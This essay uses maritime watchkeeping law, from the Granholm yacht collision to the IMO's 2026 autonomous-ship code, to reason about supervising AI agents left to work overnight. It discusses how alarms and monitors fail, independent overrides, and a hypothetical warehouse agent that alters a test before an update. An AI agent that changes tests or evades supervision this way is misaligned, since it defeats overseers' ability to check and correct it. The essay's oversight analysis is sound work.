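Much of the trial was about the lookout being sent to fetch tea. The officer of the watch had sent him below just before ten o'clock and gone into the chart room himself. The owners' lawyer conceded that this breached Rule 5, but said that the collision had already happened. The judge agreed about the timing, but this did little to help the owners, because it meant that their lookout had been at his post, with nothing else to do, and had still not seen the light.

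Granholm was negligent whether or not his account of the timing was true. An expert said that the ship's lights should have been visible from up to 14 miles away. Haight reduced this to ten miles, which a ship covers in 33 minutes at 18 knots. By his own account, Granholm had been below for less than thirty minutes when the ship hit his yacht, so its lights should have been visible before he went down. If he had gone below earlier, before the lights appeared, he had left the yacht without a lookout for longer than he admitted.

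Judge Haight also held that it was negligent to go below at all at night near a recognised route for large ships. Granholm had testified that he usually rested by day, when other crews could see his sails more easily, and Haight thought he should have done so here. An overtaken sailing vessel would normally bear less of the blame, but Haight considered keeping no lookout at night worse than keeping a poor one, so Granholm lost that advantage. He recovered $77,655, half of his proven losses.

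The thirty-minute timer was a form of periodic supervision, and by the judge's figures it left little margin. If the ship had been just out of sight, a little over ten miles off, when Granholm took his last look, the timer would have woken him about three minutes before the collision. A ship doing 25 knots would have covered the ten miles in 24 minutes and hit him while he slept. With the expert's 14 miles instead of ten, he would have had about 17 minutes to get clear of the slower ship. The safe interval between looks therefore depends on how far the watchkeeper can see and how fast the danger approaches.

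It also depends on the person seeing what is there each time they look. Granholm looked from the top of a winch and, on the judge's main finding, missed a ship that was there. A person on continuous watch who misses a light can catch it on the next sweep, but Granholm was not due to look again for half an hour. The seaman on the Express had repeated chances to see the yacht and still missed it, so continuous watching only improves the odds of seeing another vessel.

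If Rule 5 literally requires a lookout "at all times", every solo ocean voyage is unlawful, because nobody can stay awake for weeks. Pica, a licensed master, accepts that conclusion in *Prevention of Collision at Sea (Part Five)*, calling long single-handed passages "by their very nature irresponsible and contrary to the COLREGs". He also points out that a widely sanctioned solo race around the world lasts more than three months, and that each sailor must sleep for about one of them. A solo sailor could fairly reply that the rule can hardly be meant literally if hundreds of people break it in public and nobody stops the race.

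Haight did not go as far as Pica. He condemned sleeping at night near a shipping route, but his advice to rest only by day suggests some tolerance for a daytime nap. Rule 5 has no such exception, so the nap is probably still a breach, though a court might attach less blame to it. Haight acknowledged that it might seem unfeeling to condemn these sailors for sleeping at night, but wrote that they "pursue this hazardous avocation voluntarily". A company that cannot afford a night shift to watch its AI agent could expect a similar answer, since it chose to run the agent at night.

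### Why engineers may sleep

Engineers on many ships lawfully do what Granholm did. Under the STCW Code, an engineering watch can be a period of responsibility during which nobody need be in the engine room, as long as a duty engineer is on call. That engineer may be asleep but is still responsible for the watch. IMO's *Adoption Of The Seafarers' Training, Certification And Watchkeeping Code* (1995) puts the duty engineer at the same level of responsibility as an officer in charge of a watch.

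SOLAS, the international convention for the safety of life at sea, sets the equipment requirements. It allows an unattended engine room only if the ship is as safe as it would be with engineers there, in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring. Sensors detect fire, flooding and machinery faults. An alarm sounds at the engine controls and in the duty engineer's cabin or the engineers' common rooms, and also on the bridge if the officer of the watch needs to know. If nobody attends to it within a limited time, a further alarm calls the engineers in their quarters. If a fault is immediately dangerous, a safety system automatically shuts down the affected machinery.

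The main engine is a partial exception, because it may shut down automatically only if continuing to run could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or an explosion. Stopping is not always safer, since a ship that loses power in a narrow channel may be in more danger than one with an overheating engine. For the same reason, the STCW Code requires engineers to warn the bridge, beforehand if possible, of anything that will reduce speed or affect the steering.

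The code gives no equivalent permission for the bridge. It says that "at no time shall the bridge be left unattended", and the officer may not leave in any circumstances until he is properly relieved. The difference makes sense because most engine trouble shows up in a reading, such as temperature or oil pressure, and the designers know in advance which readings are dangerous. Trouble on the bridge comes from outside the ship, such as an unlit boat or a ship that turns for no apparent reason. An engineer can usually shut down a failing pump, but an officer who stops his ship still has the other ship to deal with. Leaving the engine room empty also depends on having an officer on the bridge, who has engine alarms and controls there and must check regularly that they work.

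The rules for ships at anchor support this explanation. A master has to keep a continuous navigational watch at anchor only if he considers it necessary, and an officer may check at "sufficiently frequent intervals" that the anchor is holding. The ship needs less watching once her position is stable, even though her bridge and equipment are the same. If she starts to drag her anchor, the officer must tell the master and act at once.

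### The alarm that checks whether the officer is awake

An officer alone on a warm bridge at three in the morning may fall asleep, and nobody will notice until the ship hits something. Since 2009 the IMO has required ships, in stages, to carry a bridge navigational watch alarm. Its performance standards for the device, adopted in 2002, set out a sequence:

1. The alarm stays silent for a period that the crew set at between 3 and 12 minutes.
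2. A light then flashes on the bridge, and the officer has 15 seconds to press a reset button.
3. If he does not, an alarm sounds on the bridge for another 15 seconds.
4. The alarm then sounds where the master or a backup officer is.
5. After a further 90 seconds, it sounds where other crew members can hear it and come to help. On larger ships this last delay may be as long as three minutes.

If an officer falls asleep just after pressing the button, the alarm at its longest setting won't call anyone else for twelve and a half minutes. At 18 knots, the ship covers nearly four miles in that time. That delay may be acceptable in mid-ocean, but it is far too long in a busy channel.

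The larger weakness is that pressing a button shows only that someone is awake enough to press it. The master of the Ever Smart, who looked once at a tanker and then forgot about it, was awake and giving orders, so he would have passed the test every time. To test attention, the alarm would have to require something that only a person looking out would know, such as the bearing of the nearest ship. Similarly, when supervisors click "approve" on an agent's requests all night, the clicks prove that they were there but not that they read the requests.

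MAIB also found crews who regarded the alarm as an unnecessary nuisance, and ships that kept its key or code on the bridge, where the officer being monitored could use it to switch the alarm off. Some ships' voyage recorders did not log whether the alarm was on, so inspectors could not tell afterwards. DNV, a company that certifies ships, reports in its summary *IMO III 12* that an IMO sub-committee has referred the alarm's operation, and how to trace whether it was on, for further analysis.

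MAIB also criticised older alarms that an officer has to reset by hand, rather than ones that reset automatically when he uses the bridge equipment or moves about. Automatic resets are less annoying, so crews have less reason to disable them, but they may be weaker evidence that the officer is keeping watch. Adjusting the radar at least suggests that he is paying attention to other ships, but a motion sensor cannot distinguish someone keeping a lookout from someone pacing while on the phone.

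### From one lookout to none

Shipowners have reopened the argument about the night watch. In a March 2023 paper, the Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, asked the IMO to allow night trials again, arguing that new detection technology "may possibly surpass human detection capabilities". Groke Technologies, a Finnish company that sells such technology, backed the call in August 2024, according to IBJ (2024). A Dutch shipowners' representative told India Seatrade News that replacing the night lookout would free a crew member for daytime work and reduce stress. He may well be right, but MAIB blames this same pressure on crew time for the missing lookouts.

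In February 2025, the IMO's training sub-committee agreed that the existing STCW regulation on trials also covers trials of autonomous ships, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)* (2025). That June, The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, described in *IMO's Maritime Safety Committee* (2025) a paper it had written with Mexico and Nigeria. The paper proposed safeguards for any trial that uses technology in place of the second lookout at night, and several delegations supported it.

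All of these proposals keep an officer on the bridge. Rødseth and Nordahl went further in their 2017 definitions for the Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships. They described a "periodically unmanned bridge", which the crew could leave for limited periods, for instance on the open sea in good weather, and return to if there was a problem. This would treat the bridge much as SOLAS treats the engine room.

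The hard part is getting the officer back in time. He has to wake up, reach the bridge, and work out what is happening. At night his eyes must also adapt to the dark, and the STCW Code forbids a relieving officer to take over until they have. Suppose all this takes ten minutes. A ship at 18 knots covers three nautical miles in that time, and two such ships meeting head-on come six miles closer. The sensors would then have to detect the danger from more than six miles away, because the officer still needs time to turn the ship.

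This seems achievable for large ships, which are easy to find on radar, but small craft are harder to detect. After the collision with the yacht Olympus Camera, the master of the TFL Express switched on his radar and went back to look for her. He knew roughly where she was but never found her on the screen. His officer did detect her, but only as the ship was leaving. Cameras and radar have improved a great deal since 1981, but anyone who wants to leave a bridge empty should have to show that the equipment can find a similar yacht at night from several miles away.

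### What the sleeping engineer had and Granholm lacked

A court found Granholm negligent for going to bed with an autopilot running and an alarm set, yet the law allows a ship's duty engineer to do the same every night with the ship's machinery. The main difference is that the engineer's alarm goes off when something is wrong, whereas Granholm's would have gone off after thirty minutes whether or not a ship was coming. The engineer also has equipment that can make many faults safe before he arrives, and an officer awake on the bridge who is told about the serious ones. Granholm's autopilot would have held its course even if another ship was in the way.

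A sole lookout in daylight is lawful only while the weather and traffic allow it, and help must be at hand for when they change. A machine that usually worked was not enough in any of these cases, including Granholm's, where the autopilot worked perfectly.

By these standards, the engineer at the warehouse company could have gone to bed if she had set an alert for changed tests and had also blocked updates until she answered it. With the alert alone, she would have had twenty minutes from 1.40 to wake up, find the altered line and stop the agent before the update went out at two.

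## Who keeps the watch when a ship is run from shore

A ship's engineers can sleep because an officer is awake on the bridge, but on a ship run from shore, the bridge may be empty too. The ship's cameras, microphones and radar send data to an office on land, where either an operator watches the screens or software monitors the data and alerts the operator when it detects something. If the ship hits a yacht, a court will have to decide who was in command, whether the operator was legally keeping a watch, and whether using a camera counts as keeping a lookout "by sight and hearing". The IMO has worked on autonomous ships since 2017, and so far it has a firm answer about command, a tentative one about the operator, and almost none about the lookout.

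### Four degrees of autonomy

The IMO began by searching its own treaties for rules that an uncrewed ship could not follow. Its Maritime Safety Committee finished its part of this scoping exercise in May 2021, according to IACS (2026), the association of the companies that inspect and certify ships. The exercise sorted autonomous ships into four degrees:

1. The ship has automated processes and decision support, and seafarers on board run her and can take control.
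2. People elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers on board can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, and she has no seafarers on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The most serious gaps were about people. The treaties did not make clear what "master", "crew" or "responsible person" would mean at degrees three and four, or whether an operator ashore was a seafarer. There were also gaps in watchkeeping and in rules that rely on somebody on the bridge to answer an alarm or work a control by hand.

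The word "master" matters because Rule 2 of the COLREGs makes a ship's owner, master and crew answerable for neglect. If a ship has no crew and no identifiable master, only the owner is left to answer, and the owner may be a company with no experience of keeping watch.

The four degrees were not much help in assigning responsibility, because they describe a whole ship at one moment. The same ship could be controlled by software in the open sea, by an operator near the coast and by a boarding crew in harbour. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, treats each function separately. For each mode of operation, the ship's documents should state which functions are autonomous or remote, which people or software perform them, who or what supervises them, and where those supervisors are. A company could usefully answer the same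 questions about an AI agent before leaving it to work overnight.

### A master who may be ashore

The IMO was not entirely free to do without a master in the MASS Code, because the code has to conform to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the IMO cannot amend. That convention requires each country to make sure that every ship flying its flag is in the charge of a master and officers with suitable qualifications.

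A joint working group from the IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees took up this question in April 2023. According to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*, the group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its level of autonomy. The master may not need to be on board, but should have the means to intervene when necessary.

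IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records a harder argument a year later, about what a master ashore may delegate. One delegation said that a master has overriding authority over the safety of the ship, the people on board and the environment, and cannot delegate that role. It added that the existing safety management code implies a master on board, and that moving command ashore without clear conditions could undermine the whole system. The group did not require a master on board, but it agreed that a master can delegate only certain tasks and functions, not overriding responsibility and authority.

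Masters have always delegated tasks while remaining responsible for them. The master of the fish carrier Kanawaka left the watch to a novice and went to sleep, and the court still blamed him for giving the novice poor instructions. Under the same principle, the master of a ship run from shore could let software steer but could not escape blame by saying that the software was in charge. However, the group did not list the tasks that a master may delegate. The Maritime Safety Committee later decided that the code needed no separate provisions on the subject for now, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026).

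Delegates in 2024 also worried about ships that have people on board but a master ashore. If the link fails, the master can neither see the ship nor speak to anyone on her. One suggestion was that somebody on board with a master's qualifications should take over the master's tasks until the link returns. Others replied that the certificate alone would not settle whether that person could step in. The objection seems right, because that person would be taking over during a failure, perhaps without having followed the voyage.

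On an ordinary ship, the officers change every few hours while the same master remains in command, even when asleep. In an office, the master would naturally go home at the end of a shift and another would take over. Some delegates also worried that several changes of master within a short time could make it hard to fulfil the master's responsibility, although the IMO report notes that ferry companies routinely change masters this way.

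The ferry comparison is only partly reassuring. Many ferries repeat a short route, so a new master takes over a familiar situation. A ship halfway across an ocean has a history of small faults, weather decisions and half-finished repairs, and some knowledge of it could be lost at each handover. The same could happen when a company divides supervision of a week-long agent task among engineers in three time zones. Each engineer might supervise a shift competently while nobody notices that the agent has slowly drifted from its instructions.

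### Command under the 2026 code

The IMO code settles most of these arguments in a few short rules:

- A human master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, in every mode of operation.
- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of her functions.
- If there are crew or other persons on board, the master should be on board too.
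- A ship may have several masters in one voyage, but only one at any given time.
- A master who takes over command at a remote centre should first have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship.

The rule of one master at a time means that two people can never each believe the other is in command. It also lets investigators identify who was in command at any minute of the voyage. The condition on handovers partly addresses the concern about shifts, but the code sets no maximum number of changes of master and no minimum handover time. A company can therefore change masters every eight hours if it can show that each one knew the ship before taking over.

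A master may also take over a ship that is following a plan another master approved. Under the code, a navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan until the master has checked that it is correct and approved it. Suppose one master approves a faulty plan at three in the afternoon, and the ship runs aground at two in the morning under a second master. The code makes the second master responsible for the ship's safe operation at that moment. A court could still find the first master negligent, and would probably ask whether the second had enough time to discover the error.

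Requiring the master to be on board whenever anyone else is prevents a crew from being cut off from their commander. Read literally, however, the rule is strict enough that a single technician who stays on board to repair a pump needs a master there too. It also fits badly with the code's own chapter on rescue, under which people whom an empty ship picks up from the water should be able to communicate with a remote centre. Those survivors are "persons on board", and their master is ashore. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant that a ship would break the rules by rescuing someone, so the rule presumably covers only people who board in the ordinary way. A binding version would need to state that limit.

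Responsibility for a ship's safety is also different from liability to pay for damage. During the final negotiations, one state wanted the preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability for the more autonomous ships. Under strict liability, an owner pays for harm even if nobody was careless. The adopted preamble does not mention liability, so a yacht's owner would still have to rely on national law.

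### The operator's status

The code defines a remote operator as a qualified person whom a company employs or engages to operate some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre. It does not call remote operators seafarers, and it reserves the term "onboard crew" for people on the ship. Remote operators should still be at least as well qualified as the STCW rules require seafarers to be, with further training in remote operation. The centre should also be staffed so that they get enough rest.

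This settles what an operator must be able to do but leaves the operator's legal status open. That status affects pay, hours and protection at work, since treaties on seafarers' conditions were written for people who live on ships. Some delegations had wanted to bring in the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for workers' rights, but the joint working group said in 2024 that a concrete proposal was needed first. At the May 2026 session, the Cook Islands complained that the draft took too little account of the people involved, and asked how the IMO would help seafarers, particularly those from developing countries, move into other work.

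The operator may also be in a different country from the one where the ship is registered, known as the flag state. A flag state can inspect its ships, but it has no general right to send inspectors into an office abroad. One delegation told the joint working group that a remote centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag state's territory. The IMO's Legal Committee had already concluded that the two countries would need to make arrangements with each other, and the working group saw no need to pursue the matter. That could leave the victim of a collision unsure who can obtain the centre's records.

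### Treating an office as part of the bridge

The STCW Convention applies to seafarers serving on board ships. It requires the officer of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. Read literally, the watchkeeping rules don't cover an operator ashore, but a ship that sails with nobody on the bridge still violates them.

The IMO code tries to solve both problems by letting a flag state's maritime authority treat a remote operations centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, or as part of the machinery space. The STCW watchkeeping provisions may then also apply to remote operators. The code separately allows remote operators to keep a safe watch without being on the ship. They may also share the watch with crew on board if the lines of authority are clear.

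According to the IMO committee's report, one delegation objected to the draft text. It said that the provisions should not change binding requirements such as those for bridge watchkeeping. It also thought that nobody yet knew enough about how remote centres perform to decide whether one could count as part of the bridge, and wanted the IMO to wait for evidence from actual operations. The working group reconsidered the text and kept it.

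The objection is strong. An officer in a chartroom can return to the window in a few steps and feel the ship slow down or roll on the way, while an operator in an office has only the information the ship transmits. Calling the office part of the bridge doesn't supply what is missing, and it could lead a company or a court to assume that a watch kept from the office is as safe as one kept from the bridge.

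But waiting would also have carried a risk. Companies are already testing ships with remote centres, and without some such provision, their operators might have had no international watchkeeping standard at all. The compromise was the word "may", which lets each flag state decide for itself, so two identical ships under different flags could have different rules for the watch. A voluntary code also cannot amend a binding convention, and a country whose port the ship visits may reject the flag state's reading. One state reminded the May 2026 session that it had the right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

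If the remote centre is part of the bridge, the STCW ban on an unattended bridge applies there too. With no crew aboard the ship, somebody would presumably have to be on watch at the centre for the whole voyage. An operator asleep at home with an alarm by the bed would not be enough. Since a duty engineer may be on call, the centre could need a continuous watch for navigation and only a periodic one for machinery, much as on a crewed ship.

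### Whether sight and hearing must be human

Under the code, an autonomous ship has no privilege over other ships and should comply with the COLREGs, including Rule 5. Yet the code's chapters on navigation and watchkeeping do not mention sight or hearing. They require a navigation system that continuously monitors all the information needed for safe navigation, analyses the situation and predicts how it will develop. This resembles the "full appraisal" in Rule 5, but leaves open whether a person must keep any part of the lookout.

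The best argument for requiring human senses is the wording of Rule 5, which lists sight and hearing separately from "all available means". Ships already had radar in 1972, and the drafters evidently counted it among those other means. On that reading, a camera is another instrument that can help a human lookout but cannot replace one. Court decisions also support this reading, since the judges who set the tests for a competent lookout plainly had a person in mind.

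Keeping watch also requires judgment. Captain Carlsen of the Algobay saw the other ship's lights but did not find out why they were getting closer. A camera that detects every light in range does only the part of the job that Carlsen did well, which was seeing the lights.

On the other side, Rule 5 places the duty on "every vessel" and does not say who must look and listen. Judges assumed a human lookout because they had never encountered any other kind. Officers already see and hear through equipment. They use binoculars, and SOLAS generally requires a ship with a totally enclosed bridge to have a sound reception system, so that the officer of the watch can hear outside signals and tell their direction. If an officer who listens through a loudspeaker is keeping a lookout by hearing, it is hard to explain why an operator on shore who hears the same sound through a headset is not.

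Requiring human eyes on board could also leave some ships outside the COLREGs' crossing rule. That rule applies only to vessels in sight of one another, and under Rule 3 vessels are in sight only when one "can be observed visually" from the other. If observing visually requires a person on the ship, two ships with no one aboard could meet on a clear day without legally being in sight, and neither would have to give way under that rule.

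These arguments work well for an operator who follows live pictures and sound, because a person is still seeing and hearing. A court can ask whether the picture was sharp enough, the delay short enough and the operator attentive enough. The arguments work less well for software that watches alone and calls a person only when it detects a danger. Nobody sees or hears anything until the call, so the shipowner would have to argue that Rule 5 is about preventing collisions and that software does this at least as well as a seaman. The shipowner would need evidence for that, and even the governments and shipowners who asked for new night trials in 2023 said only that the technology might outperform people.

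The IMO code's definitions lean towards allowing software to keep watch. They define an "agent" as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions", which is broader than the term's usual meaning in AI. Control actions include gathering and analysing information, which is most of what a lookout does. Under these definitions, software can do the looking and other software can supervise it.

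Even when software keeps the watch, however, the code does not let it take the blame. The code requires a human master throughout, and the people managing the ship should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. Software should also be traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it.

The same division would suit AI agents quite well. The warehouse company could have a second AI system read the agent's log all night, a task no engineer would want or do well. The company would still need a named person in command at 1.40 a.m. who was able to stop the update. If that person was asleep and the second system missed the altered test, the company could not defend itself by saying that the system was keeping watch. Whether relying on the system was careless would depend on how well it had performed before and how soon a person could have acted on its warning.

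The code supplements the COLREGs and cannot amend them, so it does not decide what Rule 5 means. Unless the IMO amends or interprets the rule, the first authoritative answer may come from a judge after a collision.

### A binding code in 2032 or later

The IMO first planned to finish a voluntary code in 2025 and a binding one in 2028, as IACS notes. It finished the voluntary code in May 2026 and invited governments to put it into effect from 1 July. The voluntary code covers cargo ships, but only where the flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient for their autonomous or remote functions. The IMO now aims to adopt the binding code in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032.

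Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, and accepted that it might have to revisit the date. The sceptics are probably right, since the voluntary version came a year late and left open the hardest questions about the watch.

In the meantime the IMO plans an "experience-building phase", during which governments and companies will report how the code works in practice. The Maritime Safety Committee agreed to deal with training and watchkeeping in steps, with general provisions in the voluntary code, guidance during the experience-building phase, and binding standards later. In May the working group ran out of time to design the phase, so the committee left that work for its December 2026 session, along with a reporting template, specifications for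 a shared data store and detailed requests to the IMO's specialist sub-committees.

Delegates disagreed about how much to ask for. Some wanted standardised reports and a solid body of evidence, and others warned against burdening companies or countries with few technical staff. One view in the IMO report was that the 2030 date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, wanted strict timelines so that the binding code would not be delayed.

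The design of the reports matters because there will be few ships to learn from. The current stage of Japan's autonomous shipping project, one of the larger efforts, uses four vessels and two remote centres. Even the larger night lookout trials of the 1990s were too small to show much about collisions. If governments collect only accident reports, they will learn very little by 2030. They would learn more from recording how often operators had to take over, how long they needed to understand the situation, and which vessels the software missed but a person saw. Those records would also help answer the delegation that thought it too early to call an office part of the bridge.

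## The equipment and procedures that replace a watch on the bridge

An officer on a bridge sees that something is wrong, works out what it means, acts on it and records it in the log. When the bridge is empty, the MASS Code divides that work between equipment on the ship and people ashore, and adds a plan for times when those people cannot reach the ship. Much of this would suit an AI agent, but some of it depends on things ships have and software often lacks.

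An invented voyage shows how the safeguards work together. A cargo ship with nobody on board is crossing the Atlantic at 14 knots on a clear night, 800 miles from land. Software steers the ship, and a master and an operator are on duty at a remote operations centre. The ship has two radars, several cameras and two satellite links. At 2 a.m. one radar fails. At 2.30 both links go down for an hour. The code is voluntary, so it recommends the safeguards below but does not require them.

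### Limits for each system and for the ship

Paragraph 8.3 of IMO's code sets limits at two levels. Each autonomous or remote system has its own design limits, such as a maximum wind speed or wave height, and should be able to detect whether it is within them. The ship as a whole has operating limits, which the code calls its operational envelope. These cover where the ship may sail, in what weather and traffic, and with what communications coverage, as well as how tasks are divided between people and software. One example in the code's annex caps the number of other ships within six nautical miles.

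A system can be outside its own limits while the ship is still within the ship's limits. The code's term for this is a "degraded state". Suppose the navigation system on the Atlantic ship needs both radars at night, but the ship's operating limits allow one radar as long as an operator ashore can see through the ship's cameras. At 2 a.m., with only one radar working, the navigation system is outside its limits, but the ship carries on because it is still within its own.

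Park and Kim (2025), in *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship*, looked for hazards in this in-between condition, using a method that considers unsafe commands as well as broken parts. They listed 31 unsafe actions or omissions and 92 scenarios in which these could cause a loss. In some, a backup sensor never starts, or the software switches erratically between sensors and gets conflicting readings. The scenarios come from published work, past incidents and expert workshops, so they show what could go wrong but not how often.

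The code is less explicit about how anyone detects that the whole ship has left her limits. Under paragraph 8.3.2.2 each system checks its own limits, and under paragraph 18.2.4 operators ashore are expected to know when the ship is outside hers. In the example, she leaves them at 2.30 because the links have failed. The operator may well work that out, but he cannot signal the ship. Equipment on board therefore has to detect the combination of one radar and no link, and her designers have to have anticipated it.

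### A continuous machine watch and an "appropriate" human one

Under paragraph 16.4.2, the navigation system should continuously monitor everything it needs for safe navigation. The standard for people, in paragraph 14.3, is only an "appropriate and effective" watch, with duties designed to keep the watchkeepers attentive. The code's provisions on manning and watchkeeping do not set an interval between checks.

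This is partly deliberate, since the IMO has left detailed watchkeeping rules for later. Also, a single interval would not suit every voyage, as the thirty-minute timer on the Olympus Camera showed.

The drawback is that a company can call almost any routine appropriate until a flag state or a court disagrees. If the operator in the example checks the ship every half hour and last checked at 1.55, he will next check at 2.25, five minutes before the links fail. Unless the flag state treats the centre as part of the bridge and requires a continuous watch, he depends on an alarm to learn about the radar.

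### One alert for one problem

Under paragraph 13.3, each situation should produce no more than one alert where practicable, and the system should keep the number of alerts down, especially high-priority ones. An alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response. Only the station of the operator in charge of that task should require a response, although other stations may display the alert. The master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times.

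If a radar fails at 2 a.m. and the ship has no spare, the operator should get one alert reporting both facts, rather than separate alarms from the radar, the tracking software and the collision-avoidance system. Under paragraph 13.4, the loss of a backup should raise an alert. So should a critical system that is about to go outside its limits, so that the operator can be warned before it fails.

If the operator does not respond to a fire alarm, paragraph 20.2.4 provides for a second alarm at the control stations and throughout the ship, though on an empty ship only the alarm ashore will reach anybody. For alerts in general, the code adopts the basic principles of the IMO's existing standards for bridge alarms.

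### Time to understand and power to override

Paragraph 8.7 requires that the people managing the ship can interpret its systems' reports, verify the software's decisions and override them. They should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they take over. The code does not specify how much time is ample. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on highly automated inland vessels which suggests that people can need more than 20 seconds to take control even in simple cases. It also cites a survey about conventional merchant ships which suggests that they can need minutes, partly because they have to get to the controls.

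The operator in the example has half an hour, which should be plenty of time if he responds to the alert. He can compare the remaining radar with the cameras and slow the ship while the links still work. A careful operator would probably slow it at once, even without knowing that this is his last chance to act.

Under paragraph 16.5, the means of override should be simple to operate, work immediately, and be independent of the system they control. Independence matters because people usually override a system when it is misbehaving, and a stop command that has to pass through the faulty software may never take effect.

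*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) proposes an automatic override that is at least partly independent of the main processor. The main processor runs the ship while a backup with simpler software monitors it. If the main processor sends data too slowly or gives a potentially dangerous order, the backup cuts that processor's power, steers for the nearest safe pickup point and sends a message to the control station. The override would still work if the ship's communication links were down. The difficulty is that the backup's simpler software has to recognise a dangerous order from more sophisticated software.

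The draft code that Christensen and colleagues worked from required that people be able to override the navigation system "at all times". The adopted paragraph 16.5 drops those words and requires override from the places "where control of navigation can be exercised". The new wording is more realistic, because people ashore cannot override the system when they have lost contact with the ship.

### When the links fail

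Under paragraph 17.2.5, the connection should survive any single failure, so the ship has two satellite links. At 2.30 she loses both because the power supply they share fails. Park and Kim warn that although a spare protects well against the failure of one part, a shared cause can disable the part and its spare together.

Under paragraph 17.2.9, companies should monitor the connection and have measures ready for losing it, including a fallback state "when necessary". A ship that loses its link therefore need not always enter fallback, and might safely sail on if it is in good order on an empty ocean. But if it loses communication after a security incident, it should enter a suitable fallback state until secure communication returns. IMO's committee report records a view that the code still does not cover connectivity in enough detail, and that connectivity needs international oversight similar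 to that for the maritime distress system.

With one radar and no operator, the ship in the example is outside her operating limits. Under paragraph 8.4, she should now enter a fallback state that the company has already defined and assessed for risk, with procedures it can test. She may need more than one fallback state, depending on the risks. The record attached to her safety certificate lists the conditions for entering each state and the planned response. Here the plan is to slow to five knots, keep her bow to the swell and continue avoiding other ships using the remaining radar and the cameras.

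Stopping completely might not be safer, though it would be simpler. A stopped ship may roll heavily and cannot quickly get out of anyone's way. Paragraph 23.2.5 provides for anchoring gear that works in a fallback state, but a ship cannot anchor in the middle of the Atlantic.

Christensen and colleagues tested whether staying put is a good default in harbours. They collected 40 camera images of hazards such as a fire, a diver's flag or a person in the water, drew possible paths on them, and had at least 11 people judge each one. At least 60 per cent of the raters accepted staying put in only 18 scenes. An AI model that could choose a path or stay put made an acceptable choice in 27, and took about 16 seconds to choose. Forty scenes are too few to show precisely how much better the model was, and the researchers picked scenes in which the right action depended on understanding the hazard.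 But the raters' answers are still good evidence against treating "stop" as safe everywhere.

Under paragraph 8.4.5, the ship should be able to notify remote operators when she enters a fallback state, but with both links down she cannot. The operator sees only that the connection has gone, so he has to rely on the written plan to know that she has slowed down and where to look for her. The plan therefore has to be specific. Paragraph 8.5 calls for a contingency plan in case she cannot keep to the fallback state, as might happen if the second radar then failed too. The centre might, for example, ask the coastguard to warn nearby ships.

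### Getting control back and keeping a record

At 2.31, before he realised that the links were down, the operator ordered a turn to starboard. If the system stored that order, it could reach the ship at 3.30, when another vessel might be in the way. Park and Kim include a similar case, in which an outdated command turns a ship on to the wrong route, and another in which conflicting commands make the ship swing between two courses.

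Paragraph 18.2.5 guards against both. The centre and the ship should be able to synchronise all the necessary information when control passes between them. Two places cannot have control at the same time, and displays in the centre and on board should show which one has it. The transfer should never leave nobody in control. In the example, the operator should find out where the ship is and what she is doing, cancel his old order, and only then take over or let her resume her voyage.

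Investigators may later want to know what happened during the missing hour. Paragraph 9.10 requires electronic records detailed enough to reconstruct the whole operation, including the software's decisions, and the company should keep them for at least 30 days. Until 3.30, the record of what the ship did after the links failed exists only on board. If the ship sank before then, investigators would have to recover the record from the wreck or from a recorder that floated free. The code calls for ways to protect and retrieve such data.

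An earlier draft also provided for automatically storing the time of any degraded state or fallback response, on board and at the centre. In *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS proposed deleting this provision because they thought others, including the general one on records, already covered it. The adopted code omits it. They may be right that the general wording is broad enough, but a specific rule would have made it harder for a company to leave the times that matter most after an accident out of its records.

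### Several ships in one centre

In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean crossings, and to lose skills and "ship sense" because they seldom need to intervene. The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, and experiments are needed to find out how many one person can watch properly.

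Paragraph 5.9.4 requires a separate document for each ship, stating the minimum staff needed to operate that ship. The centre also needs a joint plan for watches and other tasks, which every flag state that issued one of those documents must approve. The joint plan is important because the documents could all name the same operator, and each would look adequate by itself even if four ships needed him at the same time.

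Under paragraph 6.4.2, if a centre has approval for operators to control one ship and the company adds a second, it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval. This seems too weak. A second ship can halve the attention the first one gets, so a review ought to be automatic.

### The counterparts for an AI agent

The counterparts below are for a company that leaves an agent to work unattended. Some are easy to provide, and a few are better than anything a ship can have.

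| Safeguard on a ship | Counterpart for an AI agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits (8.3) | Permissions that fix which systems the agent may change, when and by how much | Partly, because an agent can do harm within its permissions |
| Continuous sensing (16.4.2) | Separate software that checks each action and its effects | Well, where the company can measure the effects |
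| Human watch (14.3) | A named supervisor with a written routine for checking | Well, but "appropriate" would be just as vague |
| Alerts (13.3) | One message for each problem, with its likely consequences, to the supervisor and whoever is in overall charge | Well, if the agent cannot suppress it |
| Time to understand (8.7) | A pause before any risky step until the supervisor answers | Often better than on a ship |
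| Override (16.5) | A control outside the agent that cuts off its access | Partly, because work it has already started may continue |
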